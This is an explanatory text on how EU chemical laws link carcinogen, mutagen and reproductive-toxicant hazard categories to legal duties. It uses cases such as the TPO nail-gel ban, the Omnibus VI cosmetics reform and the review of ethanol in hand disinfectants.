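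The revision sets limits for cobalt and its inorganic compounds, polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons (chemicals that form when coal, oil or tar is heated), 1,4-dioxane and isoprene. In the Council's negotiating text, the limit for inhalable cobalt dust is 0.02 mg per cubic metre for the first six years and 0.01 mg after that. According to EPRS's *Sixth review of the Carcinogens, Mutagens and Reprotoxic Substances Directive (CMRD)* (2026), a briefing by the Parliament's research service, the final agreement kept the proposed limits but gave industries that work with polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons seven years to adapt instead of six.

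Isoprene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, is in Category 1B. The Commission left it out of its proposal because workplace exposure was already below the health-based limit ECHA had identified. Parliament and the Council added it anyway, with a limit of 3 parts per million in the Council's text. If the Commission was right about exposure, the limit will prevent few cancers now and should cost little, but inspectors will be able to enforce it if exposure rises.

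IARC has put welding fumes in Group 1, but they have no harmonised classification under CLP. Nobody sells welding fumes, and their composition depends on the metal and the method. The worker directive has a separate list for such cases, and the sixth revision adds to it work with fumes that contain substances in Category 1A or 1B. The Council's text also changes the directive's definitions so that processes can be listed for their mutagenic or reproductive effects.

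The Council expects the sixth revision to prevent about 1,700 lung cancers and 19,000 other illnesses over 40 years, according to The Brussels Times' *Welding fumes classified as workplace threat under updated EU safety rules*. That is about 43 lung cancers a year. EPRS estimates that carcinogens at work cause around 80,000 deaths a year. Many of those deaths result from exposures decades ago that no new limit can undo, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. It still shows how slow it is to regulate one substance at a time, and why the general duty to replace carcinogens matters for substances without a limit.

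### Pesticides, biocides and toys

EU pesticide law requires approval of each active substance, the ingredient that kills the pest. It bars approval of carcinogens in Category 1A or 1B unless people's exposure is negligible under realistic conditions of use, for example because the product stays in a closed system. Residues in food must also stay within a very low default limit, normally 0.01 mg per kilogram. A manufacturer cannot get around these conditions by showing that ordinary exposure would be safe.

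The EU can also approve a substance for up to five years if it is needed against a serious danger to plant health and no other method works, including non-chemical ones. This exemption does not cover Category 1A carcinogens, or those in Category 1B that have no safe threshold. It is one of the few provisions that can treat "known" and "presumed" carcinogens differently.

Neither exemption applies to mutagens in Category 1A or 1B, so the approval criteria effectively ban them. A Category 2 carcinogen can be approved after an ordinary risk assessment, but it cannot be a "low-risk" substance, a status that brings a longer approval.

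The rules for biocides, such as disinfectants and wood preservatives, also normally exclude active substances in Category 1A or 1B, but they allow broader exceptions than the pesticide rules do.

Toy safety law bans substances in all three categories from the parts of a toy that a child can reach, but the general concentration limit is ten times higher for suspected carcinogens (Category 2). The Commission can also permit a particular use after a scientific committee has found it safe, but for Categories 1A and 1B there must also be no suitable alternative. A new toy regulation will replace the current directive in August 2030 and will keep all three categories in the ban.

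### Why the main line falls between 1B and 2

Except for those on toys and cosmetics, the laws in the table have their main dividing line between Categories 1B and 2. Reclassifying a substance from 1B to 1A leaves the duties nearly the same, but reclassifying it from 2 to 1B can bar it from whole markets. The bans for toys and cosmetics also cover suspected (Category 2) carcinogens, as do some milder duties under other laws. For instance, employers must assess the risk to pregnant workers from carcinogens in any of the three categories, and waste can count as hazardous if it contains at least 1% of a Category 2 carcinogen.

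The line between categories 1B and 2 is older than CLP. The EU's previous classification system also had three categories for carcinogens, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Its second category, roughly today's 1B, was for substances that "should be regarded as if they are carcinogenic to man", so it made sense to give them the same warning and restrictions as proven human carcinogens. Later laws adopted this division, and CLP renumbered the categories.

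Known human carcinogens generally cause tumours in animals when researchers test them adequately, so IARC has long considered it plausible that a substance with sufficient animal evidence is also a hazard to people. The inference can be wrong, as it was for the invented dye B, but the second step of classification allows for that.

There is also an ethical argument against starting the strict duties at Category 1A. Human evidence usually exists only after many people have been exposed for years and some have developed cancer, so regulators would have to wait for those cases. A new chemical, or one that only a few hundred people handle, might never reach 1A, however dangerous it was.

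Neither argument works as well for Category 2, where it is often unclear whether the substance causes cancer in any species. Many of these suspicions are probably wrong, so banning every suspected carcinogen would remove useful products for no benefit. A warning does much less harm if the suspicion is wrong.

The line between Categories 2 and 1B can discourage further testing, though. The maker of a Category 2 substance that is widely used in consumer products has little reason to pay for a second animal study, because a positive result could push the substance into 1B and end those sales. The old system partly addressed this by dividing its third category into substances already studied so well that more experiments were unlikely to help, and provisionally classified substances that needed more testing. CLP does not make this distinction, so a Category 2 classification does not show whether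 a suspicion is worth following up.

Placing the line here also makes some scientific disputes matter less and others more. The dispute over formaldehyde has little effect on an EU company, because its duties are almost the same in 1A and 1B. But for the invented resin C, the choice between Category 2 and 1B would decide whether shops could sell it.

### One solvent in three categories

A hypothetical solvent, D, has four uses. A factory cleans metal parts with it. A glue remover sold in DIY shops contains 20% solvent D, and the paint on a wooden toy contains 0.3%. A pesticide company wants to sell it for killing worms in soil. Each classification below is harmonised.

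The first rat study is weak but worrying, so the EU puts solvent D in Category 2. The glue remover gets the signal word "Warning" and the statement "Suspected of causing cancer", but stays on sale. The toy remains legal because it contains 0.3% solvent D, below the 1% limit. The factory has to assess the risk, but may not have to do much more if exposure is slight. The pesticide can go through an ordinary risk assessment.

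Then a second laboratory finds malignant tumours in mice and, together with a better rat study, this makes the animal evidence sufficient. Solvent D moves to Category 1B, and much more changes:

- The signal word becomes "Danger" and the statement "May cause cancer". Mixtures now need this warning from 0.1%.
- DIY shops must stop selling the glue remover once the Commission has added solvent D to the REACH appendix. Professionals can still buy it.
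- The toy is no longer legal, since 0.3% is above the new limit of 0.1%. The manufacturer must change the paint unless the Commission permits the use.
- The factory must replace the solvent if this is technically possible, and otherwise enclose the process or minimise exposure. It must also start keeping long-term records of exposed workers.
- The pesticide cannot be approved unless exposure is negligible or the temporary exemption applies. A product that farmers inject into open soil would struggle to meet the first condition.
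- Any member state can propose solvent D as a substance of very high concern, which could eventually mean that the factory needs an authorisation.

Ten years later, a large study of factory workers finds a clear excess of kidney cancer, and solvent D moves to Category 1A. The new category changes almost nothing under these regulations. The label, the toy limit and the factory's duties stay the same. The Commission moves the solvent from the REACH appendix for 1B carcinogens to the one for 1A. If solvent D has a safe threshold, the pesticide company also loses the chance of a temporary exemption. The new evidence might matter more in court, for example to a former worker with kidney cancer seeking compensation.

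### The Fitness Check and the case for automatic links

The European Commission's *Fitness Check of the most relevant chemicals legislation (excluding REACH)* (2019) evaluated more than 40 EU laws on chemicals, including CLP and the worker directive. The Commission hired consultants to prepare for it. One of the thirteen case studies in their report, *Study on the regulatory fitness of the legislative framework* (Postle, Clarke and colleagues, 2017), covers the measures that a CMR classification triggers.

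The Commission calls automatic links "generic risk considerations", and contrasts them with a specific risk assessment, in which officials estimate the exposure from each use before deciding what to do. Automatic links also take exposure into account, but lawmakers consider it once, for a whole kind of use, when they write the law. They might reason, for example, that shoppers cannot be expected to wear respirators and that children put toys in their mouths. After that, the classification is enough to trigger the duty.

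The Fitness Check concluded that the legislation works well overall and that each approach is appropriate in some cases. It considered automatic links quicker and more predictable than specific assessments, which fit the measure more closely to the actual risk but need more data and time.

Tying duties to classification speeds up regulation once a classification exists, because officials do not have to estimate how much of a solvent escapes from each of 500 household products. Article 68(2) alone can save two years. But a harmonised classification itself takes roughly four to five years, so the whole process is not fast. The worker directive avoids most of this delay because it does not depend on a harmonised classification.

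Predictability mainly helps companies that can plan. When RAC publishes an opinion in favour of Category 1B, the maker of a glue remover can look up the legal consequences and has a year or more to change the recipe. Under a specific risk assessment, the maker might not know until the assessment ended whether the product could stay on sale. Automatic legal consequences also make it harder for one company to negotiate gentler treatment than its competitors get.

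The main objection to automatic links is that they can be disproportionate. The category does not reflect potency, so a weak carcinogen and a strong one face the same ban, even if hardly anyone is exposed to the weak one. Industry groups have long argued that regulators should assess the actual risk first. Derogations partly address this, but the company has to prepare the application, and a small firm may give up a safe product because it cannot afford to do so. A specific concentration limit can account for potency in some cases, but only if there are enough data to set one.

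Automatic links also put pressure on the classification itself. RAC may consider only the hazard, so companies cannot argue at that stage that a ban would cost too much or that exposure is low. Their best chance of avoiding the ban is to dispute the evidence on tumours, even when their real objection is to the consequences. This pressure grows with every law that refers to the category.

Automatic links may also steer companies towards substances that are no safer. A manufacturer that must replace a Category 1B solvent will look for one without a cancer classification and may choose one that nobody has tested properly. The duty to replace carcinogens works best when the alternatives have been studied about as thoroughly as the original.

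The data on whether the legislation has reduced the use of carcinogens are disappointing but hard to interpret. The European Commission reports that EU production of CMR substances fell from 39–41 million tonnes a year in 2004–2007 to about 33 million in 2016. But their share of all chemical production stayed between 10% and 12%, and the Commission concluded that substitution had "not yet occurred to any notable extent". The figures are not fully comparable over time, because Eurostat changed its categories when CLP came in. Production dipped in 2008 and rebounded in 2009 and 2010, and an unknown part of the rebound reflects that change.

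Production volume is a poor measure of harm. Much of this tonnage is probably raw material such as benzene, which chemical plants turn into other substances. Bans on consumer products barely affect it. The Commission suggests that good control of exposure may also have reduced the incentive to replace hazardous chemicals. It found clearer progress where the EU had acted against particular substances. Consumer exposure to lead, for example, fell by an estimated 89% between 1990 and 2011 after measures on petrol, paint and other sources. Those results support targeted action, but they don't show how much the automatic links contributed, and the Commission says the available statistics are not enough to link changes in the share of hazardous chemicals to EU law.

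## Cosmetics: a ban that follows from classification

Cosmetics law has one of the most direct links between a hazard category and a ban. Once an ingredient has a harmonised classification as a CMR substance (carcinogenic, mutagenic or toxic for reproduction), the EU prohibits it in all cosmetics, from toothpaste to nail polish, even if the classification is only "suspected". The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) calls this prohibition "almost automatic". Companies can ask for a derogation, but how hard it is to get one depends on the evidence category.

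### Article 15 step by step

The ban is in Article 15 of *Regulation (EC) No 1223/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), the Cosmetics Regulation. It applies only to substances with a harmonised classification. If a manufacturer itself classifies an ingredient as a carcinogen, Article 15 does not prohibit it, but a qualified assessor must still judge the finished product safe.

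Article 15 prohibits substances in cosmetics if they are classified as Category 2 hazards. The only condition for an exemption is that the Scientific Committee on Consumer Safety (SCCS), which advises the Commission on consumer products, has found the substance safe for use in cosmetics. Unlike RAC, the SCCS considers exposure, so the exemption depends on the risk. The committee estimates how much of the substance people absorb from the product and compares this with the doses that caused harm in studies.

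For substances in Category 1A or 1B, the 2009 text sets four conditions, and the ingredient must meet all of them:

- The SCCS has found the use safe, taking account of vulnerable groups and of exposure from sources other than cosmetics.
- No suitable alternative is available, and an analysis of alternatives documents this.
- The application is for a particular use with a known exposure.
- The substance complies with EU food safety law.

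In practice, the condition on alternatives probably makes the biggest difference between the categories. If the SCCS finds that a Category 2 substance is safe in nail gel, companies may use it there. For a Category 1B substance, the company must also show that no suitable alternative exists, so a use that the SCCS considers safe can still be illegal.

This makes some sense as a precaution. The SCCS might underestimate exposure, for example because people use more of a product than it assumed. Such a mistake is more likely to hurt someone if the substance really is hazardous, which is more probable in Category 1B than in Category 2. If another ingredient works as well, little is lost by giving up the hazardous one.

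Once a substance in Category 1A or 1B is on CLP's harmonised list, the Commission has 15 months to amend the lists of prohibited and restricted ingredients. It does this in batches, through acts such as *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1490* (2023). If it grants an exemption, the SCCS must review the substance at least every five years, and sooner if safety concerns arise.

Companies have few ways to produce new evidence for the SCCS. The regulation (text on EUR-Lex) also bans cosmetics if companies tested the ingredients on animals to meet its requirements. The ban's last deadline, which covered tests for reproductive toxicity, passed in March 2013. A member state can request an exception, but only for a widely used ingredient that has no replacement and raises a specific health problem. A company defending an ingredient therefore depends mostly on older studies, non-animal methods, and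 tests done under other laws.

### TPO, a hardener in nail gels

TPO (trimethylbenzoyl diphenylphosphine oxide) makes nail gel set. Under an ultraviolet or LED lamp, it splits into reactive fragments that start a chain reaction, which turns the liquid gel into hard plastic.

The main concern about TPO is male fertility. When male rats swallowed high doses for weeks, their testes shrank. The EU first put TPO in Category 2, as suspected of damaging fertility, so cosmetics could still contain it if the SCCS found it safe. In 2014, the SCCS judged TPO safe in nail products at concentrations of up to 5%, and the Commission then permitted it at that level for professional use.

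In 2021 RAC concluded that the evidence justified classifying TPO in Category 1B, presumed toxic for reproduction. It based this on animal studies rather than reports of infertility among people who wore or applied gel nails. The EU published the new classification in January 2024 and gave suppliers until 1 September 2025 to comply. In May 2025 the Commission added TPO to the list of prohibited cosmetic ingredients, also effective 1 September 2025.

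No company appears to have applied for a derogation. An applicant might well have obtained another favourable opinion from the SCCS, although the committee would have had to consider the evidence that persuaded RAC. Showing that no suitable alternative existed would have been harder, because other hardeners were already on sale, including a close chemical relative called TPO-L, and many brands had switched before the deadline.

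The ban had no sell-off period, so from 1 September shops could not sell gels with TPO and salons could not use up their stock. The industry had known RAC's opinion for about four years by then, but a small salon is unlikely to follow RAC's work, and the Commission's act came less than four months before the ban.

Industry representatives argued that customers' exposure was tiny. The rats swallowed TPO every day, whereas a customer has a thin layer on her nails, which are a fairly good barrier, and the lamp uses up or traps much of the TPO. These points are reasonable, but they apply less well to nail technicians, who may touch uncured gel and breathe filing dust all day. A weak lamp also leaves more TPO unreacted.

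The EU banned TPO without having to determine how large these exposures were, and nobody asked the SCCS whether its 2014 finding still held. TPO remained legal in the United States, where federal law doesn't tie cosmetics bans to classification.

TPO shows the effect of the evidence category unusually clearly, because the product and the way people used it had hardly changed since 2014. Salons could keep using TPO while it was in Category 2 because it had been found safe, but once it was in Category 1B, the existence of other hardeners was enough to remove it.

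### The exemption that lawmakers rejected

On 8 July 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen Article 15 as part of "Omnibus VI", a package that also changes the rules on chemical labels and fertilisers. The most disputed part was an exemption from the cosmetics ban for substances whose harmonised classification specifies that they cause harm when people inhale or swallow them.

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the reasoning in a passage that the negotiators dropped. People apply cosmetics to the skin, hair and nails, so they swallow or inhale them only incidentally. If a lipstick or a spray raised concerns, the Commission would ask the SCCS for an opinion and could then restrict the ingredient.

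A good scientific argument supported the exemption. CLP demands conclusive proof before a hazard statement may name a single route of exposure, so the exemption would have covered only substances for which regulators had already ruled out the same harm through the skin. *Chemicals Omnibus VI* (2026), a National Law Review article by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, calls the Commission's approach "scientifically sound".

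The argument is much weaker for toothpaste, lipstick and hairspray, because people swallow or inhale some of these products. The existing rule bans such an ingredient unless the SCCS finds it safe. Under the Commission's proposal, it could have stayed in use until someone identified a potential risk and the SCCS had assessed it. The proposal also would not have exempted TPO, because the substance's classification does not name a route, even though the rats had swallowed it.

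*The Chemicals Omnibus File and the Use of CMRs in Cosmetics* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a compromise that two members of the European Parliament considered while drafting Parliament's position. The ban would have stayed, but a Category 1 substance classified for swallowing or inhalation could have obtained an exemption without proof that there were no alternatives, which is in effect the easier test that applies to Category 2. The SCCS would still have had to review the substance before its use could continue. The compromise seems to handle the problem of lipstick better than the Commission's version.

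The deal that negotiators reached on 16 June 2026 included neither version of the exemption. The Council, which represents the member states, had deleted it from its negotiating position in 2025, reportedly in part because of Denmark, which then held the presidency. Parliament's environment committee rejected it in April 2026.

Parliament approved the deal on 22 October 2026 by 477 votes to 59, with 41 abstentions (Personal Care Insights, *Omnibus VI vote grants cosmetic companies grace periods for CMR withdrawals*). The Council gave its final approval in November. Denmark voted against and Belgium abstained (Personal Care Insights, *EU locks in CMR grace periods for cosmetics under Omnibus VI*).

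The act had not yet appeared in the EU's Official Journal when The Brussels Times reported the Council's approval. It was due to appear before the end of 2026 and enters into force 20 days after publication. Until then, the old version of Article 15 applies.

### What changes for derogations

The reform keeps the ban for all three categories and the stricter test for 1A and 1B, but cuts that test's conditions from four to two. The SCCS must find the use safe, and there must be no suitable alternative. The known exposure requirement becomes part of the SCCS's assessment, which already covered it in practice. The reform drops the food safety condition because many new cosmetic ingredients are never used in food, and complying with food law does not make a cosmetic safer.

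The Council of the EU's text also defines a suitable alternative for the first time. It must be safe and reduce the overall risk compared with the substance it replaces. It must also perform the same function about as well, be technically and economically feasible, and be available in sufficient quantities. Assessors can consider the cost of reformulating products and whether patents limit access. A company can therefore argue that an alternative that exists in the laboratory is unsuitable because small manufacturers could not afford it or obtain enough of it.

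The Commission must publish information about each substance it receives a request for, so that others can comment on the alternatives. A company that sells a competing ingredient will have a reason to reply. Within a year of the act's entry into force, the Commission must also issue guidance on how to analyse alternatives.

Companies must request a derogation within three months of the classification's entry into force. *Chemicals*, the European Parliament's announcement of the June deal, gives 12 months, but the agreed text and the reports on the final votes give three. The Council considers three months sufficient because RAC's opinion is public well before the classification becomes law. A company that waits for the classification before starting its analysis of alternatives will probably miss the deadline.

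Another change covers essential oils and other plant extracts. If an extract contains a CMR substance but is not itself classified as CMR, the ban does not apply. The Commission must ask the SCCS without delay whether that substance is safe at the levels found in cosmetics. The committee has 12 months to answer, or 18 if it needs more evidence.

### The new withdrawal periods

Under the old rules, companies had to take products off the market as soon as the ban took effect. The reform introduces separate deadlines for placing a product on the market (its first supply by a manufacturer or importer) and for making it available (which includes later sales by shops). Both periods start when the ban enters into force.

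| Outcome | First supply must stop after | All sales must stop after | Longest time from classification to the end of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 6 months | 12 months | 27 months |
| Refused because the SCCS finds the use unsafe | 3 months | 9 months | 36 months |
| Refused because an alternative exists, although the use is safe (1A and 1B only) | 24 months | 36 months | 63 months |
| Granted | Use may continue under conditions | Use may continue under conditions | No end date, but regular reviews |

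The last column adds the time the Commission has to act. It has 15 months from the classification's entry into force and can take another 12 if a company has requested a derogation. The totals include all of this time but no delay past the deadlines.

A substance that the SCCS finds unsafe gets the shortest withdrawal period, but its ban can start later than the ban on a substance that nobody defends. The total time can therefore be longer, 36 months instead of 27. A company could gain up to nine months of sales by defending an ingredient it expects the SCCS to reject.

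Companies have a stronger incentive to request a derogation when they expect a finding of safety. Suppose the ban on TPO had entered into force on 1 September 2025 under the new rules. Without a request, shops could have sold the gels until September 2026. If a company had requested a derogation and been refused only because other hardeners existed, shops could have sold the gels until September 2028, and the ban might also have started as much as a year later. Under the old rules, companies had little reason to make a request that was bound to fail because alternatives existed. Now such a request can extend sales by up to three years, provided that the SCCS finds the use safe.

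This may not be bad for public health, since the SCCS would examine ingredients that companies now abandon without a review. It could also give the committee a lot of work on ingredients that will disappear anyway. The cost of preparing a safety dossier will deter some companies, especially small ones.

### The dispute over longer sales

Industry's main argument is that the old rules forced companies to abandon or reformulate products without any gain in safety. Before the deal, the International Fragrance Association (IFRA) said it had identified half a million cosmetics on the EU market that could face reformulation if the derogation procedure remained "as unworkable as it currently is", according to Personal Care Insights' *Industry associations push back against “unworkable” EU Council Omnibus position*. IFRA is an interested party, and its figure counts products that might be affected,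 so it gives little indication of how many safe ones the ban would remove. But it does suggest why perfume makers care so much about plant extracts, since one classification can affect thousands of recipes.

The Commission estimates that the whole package will save businesses at least €363 million a year. That figure includes savings from the changes to labels and fertilisers, so the savings from the CMR rules alone must be smaller.

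Under the reform's withdrawal periods, if nobody requests a derogation, shops can sell a product for a year after a ban that would previously have removed it at once, even though no committee has found the ingredient safe. This is hard to reconcile with a joint statement by Cosmetics Europe (the industry's main association) and IFRA that the reform "does not relax any safeguards".

The European consumer organisation BEUC objects that toothpaste, deodorant and lipstick with toxic ingredients will stay in people's homes for longer, but it was relieved that the final deal dropped the most problematic parts of the Commission's proposal. In *Pandering to chemical industry risks public health time bomb*, a statement on Parliament's negotiating position in April, the Greens/EFA group in Parliament welcomed the restored ban on all CMR substances but called the vote a step back for health.

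The Left group wanted Parliament to reject the reform. It warned that carcinogens could stay in cosmetics for up to three more years without a warning label. The figure is correct, but the three-year period applies only after the SCCS has found the use safe. The Danish member Per Clausen, who proposed the rejection, also argued that allowing longer sales does not simplify the rules. He has a point, since a company now has to work out which of several deadlines applies, instead of following a single date.

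The hardest period to defend is the nine months of sales after the SCCS has found a use unsafe. The extra risk may still be small, because toxicologists usually require a wide margin between people's exposure and the doses that harm animals, and "unsafe" can mean that this margin is too narrow. For most carcinogens, a few more months add little to years of use. For substances that harm the unborn child, a few weeks of exposure at the wrong stage of pregnancy can matter, yet the reform gives them the same nine months.

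National authorities do not have to wait if the danger is serious. The Cosmetics Regulation requires them to provisionally withdraw, recall or restrict a product when they have reasonable grounds to think it could seriously endanger health, even if it complies with the rules on ingredients. They need evidence about the particular product, as the hazard category alone will not normally be enough.

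## Ethanol in hand disinfectants: strong evidence from a different exposure

Ethanol is the alcohol in wine and beer and the active ingredient in many hand disinfectants. IARC puts alcoholic drinks in Group 1, and the human evidence against them is among the strongest for any cause of cancer. CLP classifies substances rather than uses, so a classification based on evidence from drinkers would also cover the ethanol that nurses rub on their hands.

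The legal effects would not extend to alcoholic drinks, because CLP does not apply to food and drink sold to consumers. Hand gel, however, could need a cancer warning and might have to come off the market. Nail salons could replace TPO with other hardeners, but hospitals say they have no full substitute for ethanol.

### The exclusion rule for biocides

*Regulation (EU) No 528/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as the Biocidal Products Regulation, covers disinfectants, insect repellents, wood preservatives and similar products. The EU first decides whether to approve the active substance, and authorities then assess each product that contains it.

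Article 5 normally rules out approval for carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxicants in Category 1A or 1B. *Exclusion criteria*, the article's text on the British government's legislation site, also covers substances that "meet the criteria to be classified" in those categories. Biocide reviewers can therefore apply the exclusion without waiting for a harmonised classification.

The EU can still approve such a substance if at least one of three conditions is met:

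- The risk is negligible under realistic worst-case conditions of use, for example because the product stays in a closed system.
- The substance is essential to prevent or control a serious danger to health or the environment.
- Refusing approval would harm society disproportionately, compared with the risk from using the substance.

The availability of alternatives is a key consideration in this decision. A derogation can last up to five years and cover only certain uses, according to the consultancy Freyr Solutions, and member states can limit it further. The substance also becomes a "candidate for substitution", so authorities must compare each product with its alternatives before authorising it.

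Even with a derogation, Article 19 of the regulation bars products in Category 1A or 1B from sale to the general public. A gel that is mostly ethanol would be in the same category as ethanol, so supermarkets would have to stop selling it, though hospitals might be able to keep using it.

### Nineteen years of review

The Greek authorities received a company dossier on ethanol in July 2007 and assessed the substance for disinfecting hands, general surfaces, and surfaces that touch food or animal feed. Their proposed classification later changed. *Ethanol is indispensable for virucidal hand antisepsis*, a memorandum by hospital hygiene experts, records that in 2015 the Greek authority first decided to classify ethanol as carcinogenic, mutagenic and toxic for reproduction. In March 2024 it proposed only Category 2 for reproductive toxicity, according to Chemistry World and the German chemical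 industry association VCI (2024).

Alcohol is a well-established cause of harm to unborn children, so "suspected" is a surprisingly weak category if evidence from drinking counts in full. The Greek authority probably gave that evidence less weight than ECHA's experts later did. By February 2025, the working groups of ECHA's Biocidal Products Committee had proposed Category 1 for both cancer and reproductive toxicity, according to *Recommendations on Public Consultation during Biocide Active substance Approval of Ethanol* (2025), a guide by A.I.S.E., the European cleaning products industry association. The groups had not yet chosen between 1A and 1B, and mutagenicity was still under discussion. ECHA then held a 60-day consultation on alternatives.

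The proposal became widely known in October, when the Financial Times reported a working group's recommendation made on the 10th. EnviroNews Nigeria's *EU weighs ethanol ban in hand sanitisers over cancer fears* (2025) attributed the recommendation to ECHA itself, but the working groups only advise the committee. On 26 November the committee failed to agree on ethanol's hazards or on the alternatives, according to the agency's statement in EU Chemicals Platform's *ECHA’s opinion on ethanol postponed to 2026* (2025).

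On 23 February 2026 the committee supported approving ethanol for all three uses. According to *Ethanol*, a summary by the consultancy H2 Compliance, the committee found that "safe use has been demonstrated" but "did not reach a conclusion" on whether ethanol is carcinogenic or toxic for reproduction. Without such a conclusion, the exclusion in Article 5 did not apply, so ethanol did not need a derogation.

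The opinion does not bind the Commission, which drafts the approval and puts it to a vote of member state representatives. If they approve ethanol, companies will have to apply for authorisation of each product by the approval date and provide evidence that the product is safe and works. Until then, national rules apply.

Ethanol's classification has moved to CLP's own procedure. H2 Compliance expects Greece to propose a harmonised classification by 31 December 2026, again in Category 2 for harm to the unborn child. If the procedure takes the usual four to five years, a binding classification would arrive around 2031, after the biocide approval. If RAC chose Category 1A or 1B instead, the Commission could reopen the approval.

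Even a Category 2 classification, which would not trigger the biocide exclusion, would ban ethanol in cosmetics, including most perfumes, unless the SCCS found it safe for that use.

### Why the committee left the hazard open

In a podcast episode about the decision (ECHA, 2026), the committee's chair, Joost van Galen, said its members accepted that ethanol in alcoholic drinks should be considered carcinogenic and toxic for reproduction. They were not willing to draw the same conclusion about ethanol in general. Disinfectants reach people through the skin and lungs, and for those routes the data were missing or came from studies that did not follow standard guidelines.

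The dossier was formally complete, so the committee could not ask the applicant for more. New studies on the relevant routes were under way for the CLP procedure, but nobody could say when they would finish. The committee didn't want to wait, partly because the EU aims to complete its review of older biocides by 2030.

This is a sensible way to run a review, but it is hard to reconcile with the law. The test in Article 5 is whether a substance meets the CLP criteria, which concern its intrinsic hazard. Eurofins, a testing company, notes that how people are exposed to a disinfectant does not directly affect its classification and matters only afterwards, in the biocide risk assessment. On that reading, the committee considered exposure in a decision about hazard.

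Fecc's *EU Consultation* (2025), a submission by Europe's chemical distributors, argues that CLP concerns reasonably expected uses and that drinking a disinfectant is not a reasonably expected use. Under CLP, classifiers do have to consider the "forms or physical states" in which people can be expected to use a substance. But that wording most naturally refers to differences such as those between a powder and a solid block, or a liquid and a gas. Ethanol is a liquid in both alcoholic drinks and hand gel, so on this reading the wording doesn't separate the two uses.

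A.I.S.E. has also pointed out that IARC lists alcoholic drinks and has not classified pure ethanol separately, according to *酒精洗手液有毒？* (2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. But IARC has also classified the ethanol in alcoholic drinks as carcinogenic, so it does not attribute the cancers only to other ingredients.

### How much ethanol reaches the blood

The route matters mainly because it changes the dose. In 2007 Kramer and colleagues had twelve volunteers rub disinfectant on their hands 20 times in half an hour. With the strongest product, at 95% ethanol, they absorbed a median of about 1.4 grams of ethanol, roughly 2% of what they had applied. Most of the rest evaporated. Their blood alcohol peaked at about 21 mg per litre, around 4% of the usual European limit for drivers.

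That is about 0.07 grams per rub. A nurse who used the same product 50 times in a shift would absorb roughly 3.5 grams, about a third of a standard 10-gram drink. This crude estimate is probably high, since many products contain less ethanol and people often use less than the volunteers did. Hand rubs therefore seem to deliver some ethanol, but far less than regular drinking does.

BVMed, the German medical technology association, goes further in *Ethanol* (2025), saying that the evidence comes mainly from "(abusive)" drinking and is in no way relevant to hygiene. But studies have also linked lighter drinking to some cancers, including breast cancer, and ethanol absorbed through the skin is the same molecule as ethanol from wine. The drinking studies are therefore relevant to the hazard of hand rubs, though ignoring the difference in dose would greatly overstate the risk.

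### Would ethanol have qualified for a derogation?

If the committee had accepted Category 1, companies could have tried to show that the risk from disinfectants was negligible. Hand rubs are not used in a closed system, but the low absorption of ethanol would have helped their case. However, scientists have not identified a level of alcohol that is safe with respect to cancer, so regulators would have had to decide what counts as negligible for pregnant nurses and for staff who clean their hands dozens of times a day.

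The case for ethanol as essential to health is stronger, at least in hospitals. Alexandra Peters of Clean Hospitals, an international hospital hygiene organisation, says that hand hygiene, mostly with alcohol-based products, prevents up to 16 million infections a year worldwide. Without ethanol, hospitals would keep part of that protection, because some hospitals could switch to other alcohols. The European Commission (2017) has approved propan-1-ol, another alcohol, for the same three uses.

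Much therefore depends on whether substitutes work as well as ethanol. A.I.S.E. argues that no other disinfectant is as effective against viruses without a fatty outer envelope, such as norovirus and poliovirus, which are harder for alcohols to destroy. In their memorandum, the hygiene experts likewise call ethanol indispensable for killing viruses on hands. Hong Kong's food safety authority, however, advises the public that alcohol hand rubs do not effectively kill norovirus or hepatitis A virus, and that soap and water work better on visibly dirty hands. The two positions are compatible if strong hospital products kill these viruses but an ordinary gel, used briefly, does not. In that case, the argument supports a derogation for hospitals more strongly than one for an office worker's pocket gel.

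An alternative must also be available in sufficient quantities. BVMed notes that manufacturers met the exceptional demand during the Covid-19 pandemic mainly with ethanol. Supplies of propan-1-ol might be enough for an ordinary year but not for another pandemic.

Given these arguments, ethanol would probably have qualified for use in hospital hand rubs, but it is much less certain that it would have qualified for wiping down a kitchen or an office.

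### The reaction outside ECHA

The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends alcohol-based hand rubs for health care, and one of its two standard recipes contains 80% ethanol. H2 Compliance reports that WHO reassessed workplace exposure to ethanol products in 2021 and found no cause for concern, despite high concentrations in some workplaces. WHO's European office says no level of drinking is safe. WHO can give both pieces of advice because it judges each exposure separately, whereas an evidence category doesn't distinguish between exposures.

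Presseportal's *Consultation de l'ECHA relative à l'éthanol en février* (2026), a press release by the disinfectant maker Hartmann, lists the Dutch and Belgian hospital associations among ethanol's supporters. Hartmann says there is no reliable evidence that ethanol causes cancer or reproductive harm in external use. This may be true, but the committee found that adequate studies of skin and inhalation exposure were lacking. Decades of experience can rule out a large, obvious effect but not a small increase in a common cancer.

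Much of the wider alarm was about uses other than hand disinfectants. VCI warned that a severe classification would disrupt the supply of ethanol across industry, because manufacturers might have to classify their own ethanol in the same way. It wanted the Commission to stop treating harmonised classification as an "automatic mechanism". A question tabled in the European Parliament (2025) was about the cost of changing hundreds of thousands of cosmetics, cleaning products and other goods. After the November delay, Euronews (2025) quoted Christine Singer, a member of the Parliament, as calling the classification of ethanol "a far-reaching political decision".

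Her description is understandable, since so many laws attach duties to what is legally a scientific decision. A.I.S.E. urged companies to take part in the biocide consultation even if they did not make biocides, and to explain what a classification would cost their sector. That evidence was relevant to the consultation, which was about alternatives, but not to whether ethanol causes cancer.

### The objection that categories ignore potency and exposure

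Evidence tends to be strongest for substances that millions of people have taken in large doses for decades, but the category reflects neither potency nor exposure. Ethanol is an extreme example of this problem.

Boobis and colleagues made the best-known case against such schemes in *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded and serve neither science nor society* (2016). They trace the schemes to the 1970s idea that chemicals can be divided into carcinogens and non-carcinogens. Scientists have since learned that substances cause tumours in very different ways and at very different doses, and that some do so only above a threshold. IARC's scheme ignores these differences, so it puts processed meat in the same group as mustard gas.

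Boobis and colleagues argue that the resulting categories lead to needless health scares, the loss of useful products and spending on unnecessary research. People may also switch to something worse. They want assessors to consider the mode of action, the dose-response relationship and likely exposure together before anyone decides how to respond.

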